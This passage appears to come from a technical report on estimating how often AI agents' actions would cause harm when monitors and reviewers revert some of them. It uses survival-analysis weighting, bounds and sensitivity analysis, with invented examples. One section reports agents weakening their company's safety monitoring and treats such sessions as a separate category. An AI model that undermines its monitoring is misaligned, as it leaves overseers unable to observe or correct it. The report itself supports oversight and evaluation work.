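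We can test whether reviewers used only the score. If they did, then among actions with the same score, features they could not see should not predict which ones they reverted. If they reverted 30% of the billing changes that scored 4 but only 10% of the prototypes with that score, they knew something besides the score. Access records can also show whether they opened the code. Chance influences on reversion need checking too. For example, a long queue on release days is harmless only if the actions made on those days are no riskier than others with the same score.

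### A reviewer who reads the code and talks to colleagues

Most careful review involves information that never reaches the log. A reviewer may remember that a similar change broke the payment system last year, or hear from a colleague that a customer is about to start using a neglected feature. Researchers who study courts have the same problem, because a judge deciding on bail sees the defendant in person and the data don't record everything the judge sees. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only ranges for some quantities when decision-makers may know things that weren't recorded. To get a single number, it assumes that the missing outcomes are missing at random given the records, together with a strict form of positivity.

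The assumption could still hold here. The monitor may have read the same code as the reviewer, along with the agent's whole transcript, and may be better at spotting a dangerous change. If the reviewer's impressions don't help predict harm once the monitor's score is known, the assumption holds even though the reviewer relied on them. This is most plausible when the review is brief and covers only the code, and least plausible when the reviewer knows the customers and the system's history, which may not be written down anywhere the monitor can read.

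Review comments, linked tickets and chat messages can move some of this knowledge into the log. Differences between reviewers are also informative. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) considers data in which several people decide cases using both recorded and unrecorded features. Suppose a rota gives two reviewers 500 actions each, all with a score of 4. The lenient reviewer keeps 400, of which 60 (15%) cause harm, and the strict one keeps 200, of which 10 (5%) do. Under censoring at random, the two rates should be about the same. The gap suggests that the strict reviewer is using information missing from the log to pick out the dangerous changes. Equal rates would be reassuring, but they could also occur if both reviewers were using information from the same unlogged chat channel.

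### A user who gives up on a session

Users may stop working with an agent because they finish the task, run out of budget or get called away. If these reasons are unrelated to the agent's work, the sessions that continue can represent the ones that end. Some users persist even with a very bad agent, so positivity is rarely the main problem.

But users also leave because the agent has done bad work. If they noticed its code behaving oddly but didn't tell it, their reason for leaving predicts harm and isn't in the log. Tang and colleagues collected complaints, which leave out these users, and warn that the gaps are uneven because developers complain when an agent breaks an explicit instruction but often fix small bugs without comment. Even when a developer did complain, the cause was unclear from the log in 27% of episodes overall and in about half of the episodes involving faulty code.

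Evidence from HIV clinics is discouraging. *Loss to Clinic and Five-Year Mortality among HIV-Infected Antiretroviral Therapy Initiators* reports higher mortality among patients who had a 12-month gap in care, so a study that simply censored them could underestimate deaths. The researchers could not account for income, which might affect both attendance and survival. Similarly, an inexperienced user might give up early and also fail to notice a fault in code that is already running.

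The log can record the last messages, failed commands and any deletions after the session. Continuing to watch the code helps even more. If the agent's change is still in the repository, the company may be able to follow it for the full sixty days without the user, in which case the action isn't censored.

### Why rules and discretion fail in opposite ways

A strict rule makes censoring at random credible but removes the actions that the weights need. Discretion leaves some of those actions in place, but often for reasons that are not logged. Xuan and colleagues describe the same tension in clinical trials. Doctors tend to change a patient's treatment according to explicit criteria, such as a tumour passing a certain size, and trials usually record those measurements. Patients who change treatment on their own have more varied and less well-recorded reasons, but no type of patient is certain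 to change.

In their simulations with 1,000 participants and the right variables in the model, weighting was unbiased in almost every scenario. But when a fixed rule determined who departed from treatment, the estimated difference between two treatments' failure rates was off by 1.5 percentage points. For comparison, the observed rates differed by about 7 points in the base case. With the fixed rule, the overall error was also slightly larger than with no weights.

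The estimate can be badly wrong even when some high-scoring actions survive. Suppose 100 actions have the highest score and 40 of them would cause harm. If all 100 are rolled back automatically, the analyst at least knows that an estimate is impossible. But suppose a reviewer reads all 100 and keeps the 20 that look safest, of which one causes harm. Each survivor gets a weight of 5, so the estimate is 5 harms instead of 40, and the software reports no error.

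Weighting works best between these extremes, when people usually follow the score and depart from it for reasons unrelated to the action. Where it is safe, a company could create such exceptions by leaving a few randomly chosen actions in place. Otherwise, the analyst has to look for them in the log, for example among alerts that nobody opened because the queue was too long.

### Scores that rise because damage has begun

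A suspicion score may rise because a change has started to go wrong. Censoring can still be at random if the log records the new score before anyone acts on it. In an invented example, 100 actions all start with a score of 2. By day 14, ten of them have begun to corrupt data, and the monitor raises their scores to 4. Engineers, seeing only the scores, revert eight of the ten. The other two cause visible harm on day 20, and the eight would have done the same if they had not been reverted.

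An analyst who uses only the day-one scores finds that 92 of 100 similar actions stayed, gives each of the 92 a weight of 1.09 and estimates 2.2 harms. With the updated scores, the analyst finds that two of the ten actions with a score of 4 stayed, gives each of those two a weight of 5 and estimates the correct 10 harms. If the scores rise and the actions are reverted within the same weekly row, the estimate is 2.2 again.

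The assumption fails if engineers notice the early damage before the monitor does, perhaps because a server has become slow. Epidemiologists call a similar problem reverse causation, as when early, undiagnosed lung cancer changes how much a person smokes. Richardson and Rotnitzky report that Robins developed a method for this case. It requires that any disease advanced enough to change a person's smoking will be diagnosed within a known period. The method is hard to apply to agents because reverting a change may remove the fault before anyone confirms that it existed, whereas a smoker who quits can still be diagnosed.

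### Monitoring that stops because of the agent

An agent can also end observation through its own actions. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. The tendency that leads an agent to do this may also make its other actions more dangerous. Once monitoring has stopped, the log may show no new scores and no later harm, and the earlier scores could look normal. An analyst who treats such a session as ordinary abandonment uses well-behaved sessions with similar scores to represent it.

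Censoring at random is more plausible if a separate system recorded the agent's attempt to stop monitoring before it succeeded, and if monitoring continued despite similar attempts in other sessions. Those sessions could then represent the lost ones. Both conditions will rarely hold, so the table should have a separate flag for monitoring lost through the agent's conduct, and the analyst should report these cases next to the main estimate. Five such cases among 1,000 actions could add between zero and half a percentage point to the harm rate. Logs that the agent has no permission to change would prevent at least some of these gaps.

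### What the data can and cannot contradict

Suppose 100 actions have identical histories. Engineers revert 40, and 6 of the remaining 60 cause harm. If the reverted actions were as risky as the rest, 4 of them would have caused harm, for a total of 10. If the engineers had spotted most of the harmful actions, 30 of the 40 they reverted might have caused harm, for a total of 36. The log is the same in both cases, so collecting more actions of this kind would not help us tell which total is right.

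*On the testability of the CAR assumption* (Cator, 2004) treats this problem in general. CAR stands for coarsening at random, which includes censoring at random as a special case. It means, roughly, that what we observe depends on the full truth only through the part we observe (*On Causal Inference for the Survivor Function*, 2025). Cator confirms that when follow-up stops, as it does for a reverted action, no pattern in the data can contradict the assumption.

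Other kinds of data can contradict the assumption of censoring at random. Suppose a company inspects each action only once, on varying dates, and damage never repairs itself. If the assumption holds, later inspections should find at least as much damage as earlier ones. If they find less, the inspection dates must be related to risk. But the expected pattern can also appear when the assumption is false, so finding it doesn't confirm the assumption.

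The most direct evidence comes from the people who reverted the actions. Xuan and colleagues advise trial planners to collect the reasons for departures from treatment as well as their timing. For agents, a required field in the rollback tool would collect these reasons, and an analyst could read fifty entries and compare each with the log. An entry such as "Score was 5" supports censoring at random, while "Same bug as last spring" counts against it unless the log mentions that bug. An empty field is not evidence either way, and people may cite the score because it is easier than explaining a hunch.

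The analyst can also add features to the retention model and see whether the estimate changes. If adding review comments raises the estimated harm rate from 6.0% to 7.5%, and the change is too large to be due to chance, the shorter list of features was probably inadequate. An unchanged estimate is weaker evidence that the list was adequate. Xuan and colleagues tried this with a trial of 707 young people with HIV, adding body weight or body mass index to the model. Neither made an obvious difference, and they concluded that they had included all the important measured factors. But another feature was unlikely to make much difference in this trial, because only 9% of the participants had departed from the plan in any way, and removing the weights altogether changed the estimated difference between treatments by only 0.6 percentage points.

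Adding features doesn't always make the estimate more accurate, either. In one of their simulated scenarios, two factors biased the unweighted result in opposite directions and nearly cancelled out, leaving an error of 0.3 percentage points. Weighting by only one factor gave an error of 0.3 or 0.5 points, depending on the factor. An agent's log could contain similar opposing biases if engineers revert dangerous changes while teams abandon harmless prototypes. A model that captured only one of these habits could then give a worse estimate than no correction.

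## When reversions depended on signals that were not logged

People who revert an agent's actions often know something about those actions that the log doesn't record. An unlogged signal is information that influenced a reversion or abandonment but is missing from the analyst's data. If the signal also predicts harm, weights based on the logged suspicion score leave the estimate biased.

Signals that led to a reversion can be missing from the logs for ordinary reasons. A company might delete an agent's written reasoning after a week because it may contain customers' private details, but by then an engineer has read it and reverted the action. A monitor may use a probe, a small classifier that reads the agent model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to its output), and the activations may take up too much space to store for every session. A second monitor, run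 by the security team, may alert the on-call engineer without adding anything to the analyst's table. The company may also store only whether a score crossed the alert threshold, so the analyst can't distinguish between scores on the same side of it, although the engineers could. Reviewers also rely on things they remember that nobody wrote down.

In most of these cases, the company can save the signal without saving the material it came from. It could keep the probe's output and discard the activations, or keep a monitor's score of the agent's reasoning and delete the text. The text is worth keeping when the company can keep it. *Triage Score* (2026) analyses judges' decisions about defendants awaiting trial, and argues that unrecorded factors are unlikely to bias the results because the researchers have everything the judges had, including the affidavits describing each arrest. The argument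 would fail if the judges had also relied on how a defendant behaved in court.

It is easy to overlook how much attention each action gets. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), which proposes tracking how often experts override AI outputs, warns that experts examine high-stakes cases more closely and may override more of them even when the outputs are no worse. Logs of agent actions should therefore record what was at stake as well as how suspicious each action looked.

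### A warning sign that only the reviewers saw

Suppose half of the 200 high-scoring actions in the running example have a warning sign, such as a remark in the agent's reasoning about skipping a test. Reviewers read the warning sign before the company deletes it and revert nearly every action that has one.

| High-scoring actions (all numbers invented) | Actions | Harms if all had stayed | Reverted | Left in place | Harms seen, on average |
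|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the sign | 100 | 35 | 95 | 5 | 1.75 |
| Without the sign | 100 | 5 | 55 | 45 | 2.25 |
| All | 200 | 40 | 150 | 50 | 4 |

As before, reviewers revert 150 of the 200 high-scoring actions, and 40 of the 200 would cause harm if left alone. But the reviewers are now good at picking out the dangerous ones, so the 50 they keep cause 4 harms instead of 10. The 720 low-scoring actions left in place still cause 18 harms.

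The unweighted estimate is 22 harms out of 770, or 2.9%. Weighting on the score counts each high-scoring survivor as four actions, which gives 36 harms out of 1,000, or 3.6% (20 harms from low-scoring actions and 16 from high-scoring ones). The true risk without reversion is 6.0%, so the weights remove only about a quarter of the error. The usual checks would not reveal the remaining error, because the weights add up to 1,000 and the model correctly predicts that reviewers revert 75% of high-scoring actions.

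If the company had logged the sign, the five survivors that carry it would each get a weight of 20, and the 45 without it would each get a weight of 2.2. The weighted harms would then be 35 + 5 + 20 = 60, which restores the 6.0%. But the effective sample size would fall to about 320, from 592 when the weights used only the score. About one time in nine, none of the five heavily weighted actions would cause harm, and the estimate would be 2.5%.

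Logging the sign therefore helps less in a small study than in a large one. With 1,000 actions, it reduces the typical error (combining bias and random variation) from about 2.6 percentage points to 2.2. With 10,000 actions, the error falls from 2.4 points to 0.7, because more data reduces the random variation but not the bias from a missing signal.

### When the bias runs the other way

Unlogged signals can also make the estimate too high. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes this happening when a model predicts heart disease from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Outcomes are known only for patients whom doctors send for diagnostic tests, and doctors use more than the ECG to choose them. If doctors know about signs of disease that don't appear on the ECG, tested patients with a normal ECG are sicker than untested patients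 with a normal ECG.

Reversion can have the same effect, as can abandonment when teams mostly drop harmless prototypes. Suppose that half of the 200 high-scoring actions are now tightly connected to the payment system, which makes them dangerous but also hard to remove. Of these, 35% would cause harm, and engineers revert 55%. The other half are isolated prototypes, of which 5% would cause harm, and engineers revert 95%.

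Engineers now keep 45 of the dangerous actions and 5 of the prototypes, and see 16 harms among them. Weighting on the score counts these as 64 harms, for an estimate of 8.4%. The unweighted estimate of 4.4% is closer to the true 6.0% because two errors partly cancel. Engineers revert more of the high-scoring actions, which makes the estimate too low, but the high-scoring actions they keep are mostly dangerous ones, which raises it. Weighting on the score corrects only the first error, so the weighted estimate is too high.

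The weighted estimate is too low if the unlogged signals helped people revert dangerous actions, and too high if the signals led people to keep or watch those actions.

### What judges know about defendants

Researchers have studied unlogged signals most closely in courts. Over 60% of the US population lives in places where judges can consult algorithmic risk scores when deciding on pretrial release, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). Any evaluation of these scores runs into the selective labels problem mentioned earlier, as D'Amour points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025).

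*Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung, Feller and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difficulty with 165,055 cases of nonviolent offences in which judges decided whether to set bail. The data include 64 features of the charges and the defendant, but not the defendant's demeanour, which the judges saw. Judges released 69% of defendants without requiring payment, and 15% of these missed a court date. Among the 31% for whom judges set bail, 9% missed one, but nobody knows how many would have missed one if released without payment.

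Jung and colleagues estimated how many defendants would miss court under different release policies, allowing for one unseen factor that influences both the judge's decision and the defendant's chance of appearing. For policies that release almost everyone, the standard estimate fell below the range of plausible values from their model, because defendants who had to pay bail were probably riskier than they appeared from their records. The ranges were wider for policies that differed more from what judges did. The risk without reversion corresponds to the rate of missed court dates if everyone were released, so the company that reverts the most actions will have the least certain estimate.

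An unseen factor can even reverse a ranking of risk. In an invented example, Jung and colleagues suppose that young defendants are riskier than old ones on average, but that judges demand bail from young men, the riskiest group, and release everyone else. Among released defendants, 5% of the young and 10% of the old miss court, so an analyst who knows only their ages would think the young are safer. Similarly, if reviewers revert nearly every dangerous high-scoring action, the high-scoring actions that remain could cause harm less often than low-scoring ones, making a good monitor's high scores look like a sign of safety.

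### Bounds on the missing harms

The most cautious response is to assume nothing about the reverted actions. In the example with the hidden warning sign, 22 of the 1,000 actions caused visible harm. The risk without reversion is therefore between 2.2%, if none of the 230 reverted actions would have caused harm, and 25.2%, if all of them would have. The lower bound equals the risk under oversight, and the upper bound equals the composite risk, both defined earlier. The gap between them is always the share of actions that people reverted, however many actions the company records.

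A range this wide can still be enough for a decision, as it is here if the company would withdraw the agent at any risk above 2%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* applies similar reasoning to decision algorithms that should be accurate and fair for two groups of people. In some cases, its method can construct a replacement algorithm that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

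To narrow the range, the analyst has to assume something about the reverted actions. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) gives a general framework in which the analyst assumes a limit on how far the risk of unseen cases can differ from that of similar seen cases.

A proxy, an imperfect substitute for the outcome that is available for every case, can be used to set the limits. Lenders, for example, can check whether a rejected mortgage applicant defaulted on a credit card. A company could replay both kept and reverted changes in a test environment to see which fail. Suppose the replay matches the real outcome for 95% of the high-scoring changes that stayed in place, and 25% of the reverted ones fail the replay. If the replay is also wrong for 5% of the reverted changes, between 20% and 30% of them would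 have caused harm. That would add 30 to 45 harms, and the overall risk would be between 5.4% and 6.9%.

This depends on the proxy being equally accurate for reverted and kept changes. Engineers could easily violate that assumption by reverting changes because they see dangers that the tests would miss. The replay would then be least accurate for the reverted changes.

The analyst may be able to find out what some reverted actions would have done, for example through an expensive investigation. *Hidden Tails* recommends ranking cases by how much learning each outcome would narrow the range per unit of cost. Without any assumptions, every reverted action in the example adds the same 0.1 percentage points to the width of the range. But if the analyst assumes that reverted actions are between a third and three times as risky as similar kept ones, a high-scoring action adds about three times as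 much as a low-scoring one, so it makes sense to investigate high-scoring actions first.

### Lenient and strict reviewers as an instrument

If some reviewers are more lenient than others, an action that one would have reverted may have stayed in place because another reviewed it. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* treats the assignment of reviewers as an instrument, which is something that affects whether we see an outcome but has no other connection to it. For agents' actions, an instrument has to meet three conditions:

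- Reviewers differ in how many similar actions they keep.
- Among actions with the same logged features, who reviews an action is unrelated to its risk. A random rota ensures this, but sending the hardest cases to the most experienced reviewer violates it.
- The reviewer affects the recorded outcome only by keeping or reverting the action. This fails if lenient reviewers add safeguards to the changes they keep, or check on them more often.

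In the invented rota from the previous section, two reviewers each handled 500 actions with a score of 4. The lenient one kept 400, of which 60 caused harm, and the strict one kept 200, of which 10 did. If we pool their actions and assume nothing about the 400 reverted ones, the risk could be anywhere from 7% to 47%.

The rota narrows this range because it makes the two sets of actions alike, apart from chance. In the lenient reviewer's set, at least 60 actions would cause harm without reversion, and at most 160 would if all 100 reverted actions were harmful, so the risk is between 12% and 32%. The strict reviewer's set gives a range of 2% to 62%, which doesn't narrow the estimate further. With more reviewers, the lower bound is the highest of their lower bounds and the upper bound is the lowest of their upper bounds.

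The instrument can also produce a single number, using a formula that compares the reviewers:

risk = (difference in harms per action assigned) / (difference in share kept) = (12% − 2%) / (80% − 40%) = 25%

If the lenient reviewer would keep every action that the strict one would, 25% is the risk among the actions that only the lenient reviewer keeps. It is also the risk among all actions only if, roughly, the extra leniency is unrelated to any hidden danger in the actions. This condition would hold if the lenient reviewer were 40 percentage points more likely to keep any action, with or without a warning sign, but not if the extra leniency applied only to actions without the sign. The researchers who developed the method consider the condition too strong for many applications.

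Rambachan and colleagues describe another approach, which extrapolates from real decision-makers to a hypothetical one who would select every case. A straight line through the two reviewers' results gives a risk of 17%. This assumes that the actions neither reviewer would keep are no riskier than the ones only the lenient reviewer keeps, which seems optimistic. Both 17% and 25% lie within the bounds, and we can't determine from the data which is closer to the true risk.

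The bounds were also more useful than the exact formula in an experiment. *Selectively Labeled Data* took 10,459 home loans with known repayment records, simulated ten loan officers who also responded to a hidden factor, and deleted the outcomes of the applications the officers rejected. A classifier trained using the bounds was more accurate than one trained using the formula, even when the formula's extra condition held. This is probably because the formula divides by an estimated difference in leniency, which makes it unstable. Weighting on the recorded features alone did about as well as using the approved loans without correction.

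### How different the reverted actions would have to be

Many companies will have neither a proxy nor a random rota. They can still do a sensitivity analysis, which means calculating how badly the assumption of censoring at random would have to fail to change their conclusion.

In the example with the hidden sign, let d be the harm risk of the reverted high-scoring actions divided by the risk of the retained ones. Of the 50 retained actions, 4 caused harm, which is 8%. The 150 reverted actions would then have caused 150 × 8% × d = 12d harms. Adding the 4 observed harms and the 20 estimated for low-scoring actions gives:

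estimated risk = (24 + 12d) / 1,000

| d (all numbers invented) | Risk of the reverted high-scoring actions | Estimated risk without reversion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 8% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 16% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 24% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 40% | 8.4% |
| 12.5 | 100% | 17.4% |

If censoring is at random, d is 1 and the estimate is 3.6%, the same as with the weights. In the example, the true value of d is 3. A claim that the risk is below 5% fails once d exceeds about 2.2. Rambachan and colleagues call such a threshold the breakdown level. They used it to ask how much unobserved confounding would remove the apparent difference in a credit score's accuracy between richer and poorer applicants at an Australian bank.

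Someone then has to judge whether a d of 2.2 is plausible. The logged score provides a rough benchmark. According to the score-weighted estimate, the 230 reverted actions would have caused 14 harms, a rate of 6.1%, compared with 2.9% for the retained ones, so the score alone accounts for a ratio of about 2.1. An unlogged signal as informative as the score would bring the estimate to almost exactly 5%, so the company should not make its claim unless it is confident that the unlogged signals its reviewers used were much less informative than the score.

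The formula assumes that censoring at random holds for low-scoring actions, but if the ratio were 3 for them too, the estimate would rise by only 0.4 percentage points. The small number of harms matters more. An exact 95% interval for 4 harms among 50 actions runs from about 2% to 19%, so even if we knew that d was 3, the overall risk could be from about 3% to 12%. The analyst should therefore give a confidence interval for each value of d.

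### Other ways to measure the missing signal

Published methods differ mainly in what the analyst has to guess. Rambachan and colleagues set upper and lower limits on the same kind of ratio as d. They note that a 2018 study of bail by Kleinberg and others did something similar, varying the assumed rate at which detained defendants would have missed court. With other methods, the analyst has to guess how much an unseen factor changes the odds of the decision. Rambachan and colleagues think this is harder to judge when other people made the decisions in the past, and they show how to translate such methods into limits on the ratio.

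The two scales can give very different numbers. In the example, d is only 3, but the warning sign multiplies the odds of reversion by more than 15. Jung and colleagues tested an older method that lets an unseen factor double or triple the odds of both the decision and the outcome. The warning sign in the example is much stronger than that, so tripling both odds for the high-scoring actions would raise the estimate only to about 4.0%. An analyst who treated tripling as an extreme case would be falsely reassured.

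This also happened in their tests with bail records. Jung and colleagues created synthetic cases in which they knew what would have happened under either decision, then hid most of the defendants' features. The older method's ranges often missed the truth, and were about equally wide however much relevant information the researchers had hidden. Their own model's ranges contained the truth at all three levels of missing information they tried, and were wider when more was missing. But their model must assume a particular form for the unseen factor's influence, which the data cannot fully confirm.

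A third option is to set limits on the answer and work backwards. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Trials with Irregular and Informative Assessment Times*, use a parameter α that is zero when the recorded history explains who was assessed. For a yes-or-no outcome such as harm, their assumption is:

odds of harm if unseen = e^α × odds of harm if seen

In the running example, a d of 3 corresponds to an α of about 1.3. Odds have the advantage that no value of α can imply a risk above 100%, whereas a d of 13 would.

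Gao and colleagues applied this to a trial of 301 people with uncontrolled asthma, whose appointments were often much later than planned. A clinician advised that it would be extreme if 20% or fewer, or 50% or more, had controlled asthma at any point. In one group, these limits implied an α between −0.10 and 0.53, but the 95% confidence set for that range ran from −1.25 to 1.76. For agents, if engineers were sure that the risk without reversion lay between 3% and 8%, d would have to lie between 0.5 and 4.7. This approach is only as reliable as the engineers' reasons for those limits, and they may never have seen the agent run without oversight.

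Researchers already use similar measures with AI logs. *RAW* (2026) estimates the effects of refusals in conversations with deployed language models, and reports a threshold for how robust each estimate is to unobserved confounding. An AI model labels the refusals and sometimes gets them wrong, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a second model's labels and found the same overall pattern. This agreement reduces the concern about labelling errors, but two monitors that read the same log would both miss a signal that isn't in it.

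No sensitivity analysis can find the true value of d. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* makes the same point about cardiac arrest patients whose doctors withdrew life support, noting that such analyses clarify the problem but do not show who would have recovered.

### Whether to use weights when the log is incomplete

An analyst who knows that some signals are missing still has to decide whether weighting on the rest is better than not weighting at all. Xuan and colleagues tested this in a December 2024 simulation study modelled on the HIV trial described earlier. They simulated 18 main scenarios, a base case and 17 variations, 1,000 times each.

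Most scenarios simulated 1,000 participants over eight visits until week 96. Some participants departed from their assigned treatment, which the analysis treated as censoring. Two immune measurements, the CD4 count and the CD4/CD8 ratio, influenced both departure and treatment failure. Viral load affected only failure, and two blood fat measurements affected only departure. In the base case, 39% of the control group departed from treatment, and this ranged from 21% to 60% across the scenarios.

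The aim was to estimate what the difference in failure rates between the two treatment groups would have been if nobody had departed. Xuan and colleagues obtained the true difference by simulating two million participants without departures. In 15 of the 18 scenarios, only control participants could depart, so the bias came from that group's failure rate, much as it would come from the harm rate in a study of one agent.

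They compared simple censoring, which uses no weights, with several versions of the weights. One version used both immune measurements. Others left one out, replaced it with the three measurements that should not matter, or recorded both measurements late. The weights gave unbiased results when both measurements were recorded on time, except in the fixed-rule scenario and with only 200 participants. Adding irrelevant measurements made almost no difference.

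The incomplete versions were always biased, but in almost every scenario they were less biased than estimates without weights, including when the measurements were late. The weights usually reduced precision only a little. Outside the fixed-rule scenario, omitting the weights gave a slightly smaller overall error only when the two immune measurements were highly correlated.

The exception was the scenario described earlier, in which the biases from the two measurements nearly cancelled, so weighting on only one of them either didn't help or increased the error. The payment-system example is a more severe case of the same problem.

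Xuan and colleagues conclude that weighting is generally safer, unless analysts have reason to think an unmeasured factor biases the estimate in the opposite direction from the measured ones. They consider this uncommon in trials. It may be more common with agents, because engineers revert actions that look dangerous but may hesitate to revert those that other systems depend on. An analyst should ask the engineers which way the unlogged signals are likely to bias the results, preferably before calculating either estimate.

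Comparing the weighted and unweighted estimates can't replace that conversation. In the scenario with opposing biases, the unweighted estimate and one of the partly weighted estimates had the same error, so their agreement didn't show that either was right. Xuan and colleagues do recommend the comparison for finding programming mistakes, because an analyst should be able to explain any large difference.

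The simulation also did not cover very strong missing factors. Xuan and colleagues expect weighting to still be the less biased choice in most such cases, but the remaining bias can be large. With the hidden warning sign, weighting on the score raised the estimate from 2.9% to 3.6%, but the true risk was 6.0%.

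## When a few actions carry extreme weights

In another invented example, an agent takes 1,000 actions, and the monitor gives 100 of them its top score. If left in place, each of these 100 would have a 30% chance of causing harm by day 60, so together they should add 3 percentage points to the risk without reversion. Engineers revert 98 of them on day one. The retention probability is therefore 2%, so each of the two remaining actions gets a weight of 50.

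Censoring at random holds here because the engineers simply overlooked the two surviving actions. The other 900 actions cause no difficulty. Engineers revert 90 of them, and 18 of the remaining 810 cause harm. After weighting, these count as 20 harms, which contribute 2 percentage points to the true risk of 5.0%.

| Survivors that cause harm (all numbers invented) | Probability | Points added | Estimated risk |
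|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.49 | 0 | 2.0% |
| One | 0.42 | 5 | 7.0% |
| Both | 0.09 | 10 | 12.0% |

The average addition is 3 points, so the estimate is right on average, but any single study's estimate is off by at least 2 points. Almost half the time, the weighted estimate is 2.0%, slightly worse than the 2.2% the analyst would get without weights.

### No survivors or too few

If a rule had rolled back all 100 top-scoring actions, their retention probability would be zero and their weights would be undefined. Spreafico (2025), in *Positivity violations in marginal structural survival models with time-dependent confounding*, calls this a strict violation of positivity, and other statisticians call it a structural one. When retention is possible but rare, as with the two actions that were retained, the violation is called "near" or "practical".

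More data helps with a near violation but not with a complete one. Among 10,000 actions, 1,000 would have the top score and about 20 of those would survive, so the typical error in their contribution would fall from 3.2 points to 1.0. Under the automatic rule, still none would survive.

The log may not show which kind of violation has occurred. If engineers have a 2% chance of keeping each top-scoring action, they will keep none of 100 about 13% of the time. An analyst who finds that none of 100 were kept can rule out only retention probabilities above about 3%. The rollback software's settings and the engineers' account of what they were told to do are better evidence.

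Statistical software may not warn the analyst either. A logistic regression fits a smooth curve, so it gives actions at every score some chance of staying, even where a rule reverts them all. None of the 100 actions at those scores survives to carry a weight, so they drop out of the estimate. The program gives a risk of 2.0%, or 2.2% if it divides by the total weight. Without further assumptions, we know only that the risk lies between 2.0% and 12.0%.

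With only two survivors, the analyst can read both in full. The two can reasonably represent the other 98 if they stayed in place because an alert failed to reach anyone, but not if a reviewer examined them and judged them safe. In that case, a weight of 50 magnifies the error of treating them as representative.

### Finding extreme weights

The usual summaries of the weights vary in how well they reveal the problem.

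| Diagnostic (all numbers invented) | All 812 retained actions | Without the two survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Median weight | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 99th percentile of the weights | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Largest weight | 50 | 1.11 |
| Total weight | 1,000 | 900 |
| Effective sample size | 167 | 810 |

The 99th percentile of the weights does not reflect the two survivors, because they are only a quarter of one percent of the retained actions. The analyst should therefore list the largest few weights individually. The effective sample size does show the problem, since adding the two survivors reduces it from 810 to 167.

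If reverted actions count as zero, the average weight should be 1, and here it is. This check detects incorrect weights, but it doesn't show that these correct weights are unstable. A separate check is also needed for each score band. Suppose a smooth regression estimates the top band's retention probability at 4% instead of 2%. Each of the two survivors then gets a weight of 25, so together they represent 50 actions instead of 100. The overall average is still 0.95, which looks harmless.

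Checks of balance have the same limitation. Nonomiya (2026), in *Risk-set reconstruction balance*, proposes one for studies that censor patients when they depart from a treatment strategy. For any logged feature, it is:

balance = (weighted average among those retained − average among everyone at risk) / standard deviation

With correct weights, this difference should be close to zero. In the example, top-scoring actions make up 10% of both the original and the weighted actions, so the difference is exactly zero. The check confirms that the weighted data contain the right mix of actions, but it doesn't show that two actions represent a hundred. It is still worth doing, and many researchers skip it. In a review cited by Nonomiya, 42 of 113 studies with this design assessed balance after weighting.

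The analyst should also calculate how much of the estimate comes from the top few actions. If one of the two survivors causes harm, it supplies 50 of the 70 weighted harms, or 71%. If both do, they supply 83%. If neither does, their share is zero, even though the estimate still depends on them. A more reliable measure is how far the estimate would move if one more action had caused harm. It would move 0.11 points for an ordinary action and 5 points for either survivor.

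If neither survivor causes harm, the exact upper limit on the group's risk is 78%, which would add 7.8 points to the 2.0%.

Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, suggest a parametric bootstrap as a further test. The analyst generates artificial datasets from the fitted models, so that the true risk is known, and runs the weighted analysis on each one. If engineers keep each top-scoring action with 2% probability, about 13% of the artificial datasets will have no survivors in that group. The group adds nothing in those datasets, so its average contribution is 2.6 points instead of 3.0. The weighted estimate is therefore slightly biased as well as noisy. Like the ordinary bootstrap, this test can miss the problem if neither real survivor caused harm. In that case, the analyst should repeat it with an assumed risk,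 such as 30%.

### What the remedies estimate

Petersen and colleagues describe the responses to poor positivity as moving somewhat away from the original question to estimate a quantity that the data can support. One response is to remove features from the model. Removing the suspicion score would give every retained action a weight of 1.23, but the average estimate would fall to the uncorrected 2.3%.

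Other remedies change the weights or add a second model. In the table, K is again the retention probability, and g, the share of all actions retained, is 0.812.

| Remedy (all numbers invented) | Weight of a retained action | Estimate if neither, one or both survivors cause harm | Quantity estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/K | 2.0%, 7.0%, 12.0% | Risk without reversion |
| Truncation at 10 | 1/K, but at most 10 | 2.0%, 3.0%, 4.0% | A risk that counts each top-scoring action as a fifth of an action |
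| Stabilised weights | g/K | 2.0%, 7.0%, 12.0% | Risk without reversion |
| Overlap weights | 1 − K | 2.2%, 3.4%, 4.5% | Risk among actions that engineers might have kept or reverted |
| Restriction | 1/K, or 0 for the top score | 2.2% in every case | Risk without reversion among the other 900 actions |
| Augmented estimator | 1/K, plus an outcome model | 2.0%, 7.0%, 12.0% | Risk without reversion |

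All the remedies that stabilize the estimate give less influence to the actions with the highest suspicion scores, which are the most likely to cause harm. The two remedies that keep the original question leave the estimate as unstable as before.

### Capping the largest weights

Truncation replaces every weight above a limit c with c itself. Some papers call this trimming, while others use that word for discarding the actions altogether. The expected contribution of an action shrinks by a factor that also appears in *Probabilistic index models for hierarchical survival outcomes* (2026):

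K / max(K, 1/c)

A cap of 10 cuts the average contribution of the top-scoring actions to one fifth (0.02/0.10), from 3 percentage points to 0.6. The estimate then varies much less, but it cannot exceed 4.0%, which is below the true 5.0%, even if both surviving actions cause harm.

The cap still reduces the typical overall error in the top group's contribution, from 3.2 points to 2.5. With 10,000 actions, however, the cap raises the error from 1.0 points to 2.4, because more data reduces the variation but not the bias. The best cap for the original 1,000 actions would be about 23, but finding it requires knowing the 30% risk that the analyst is trying to estimate.

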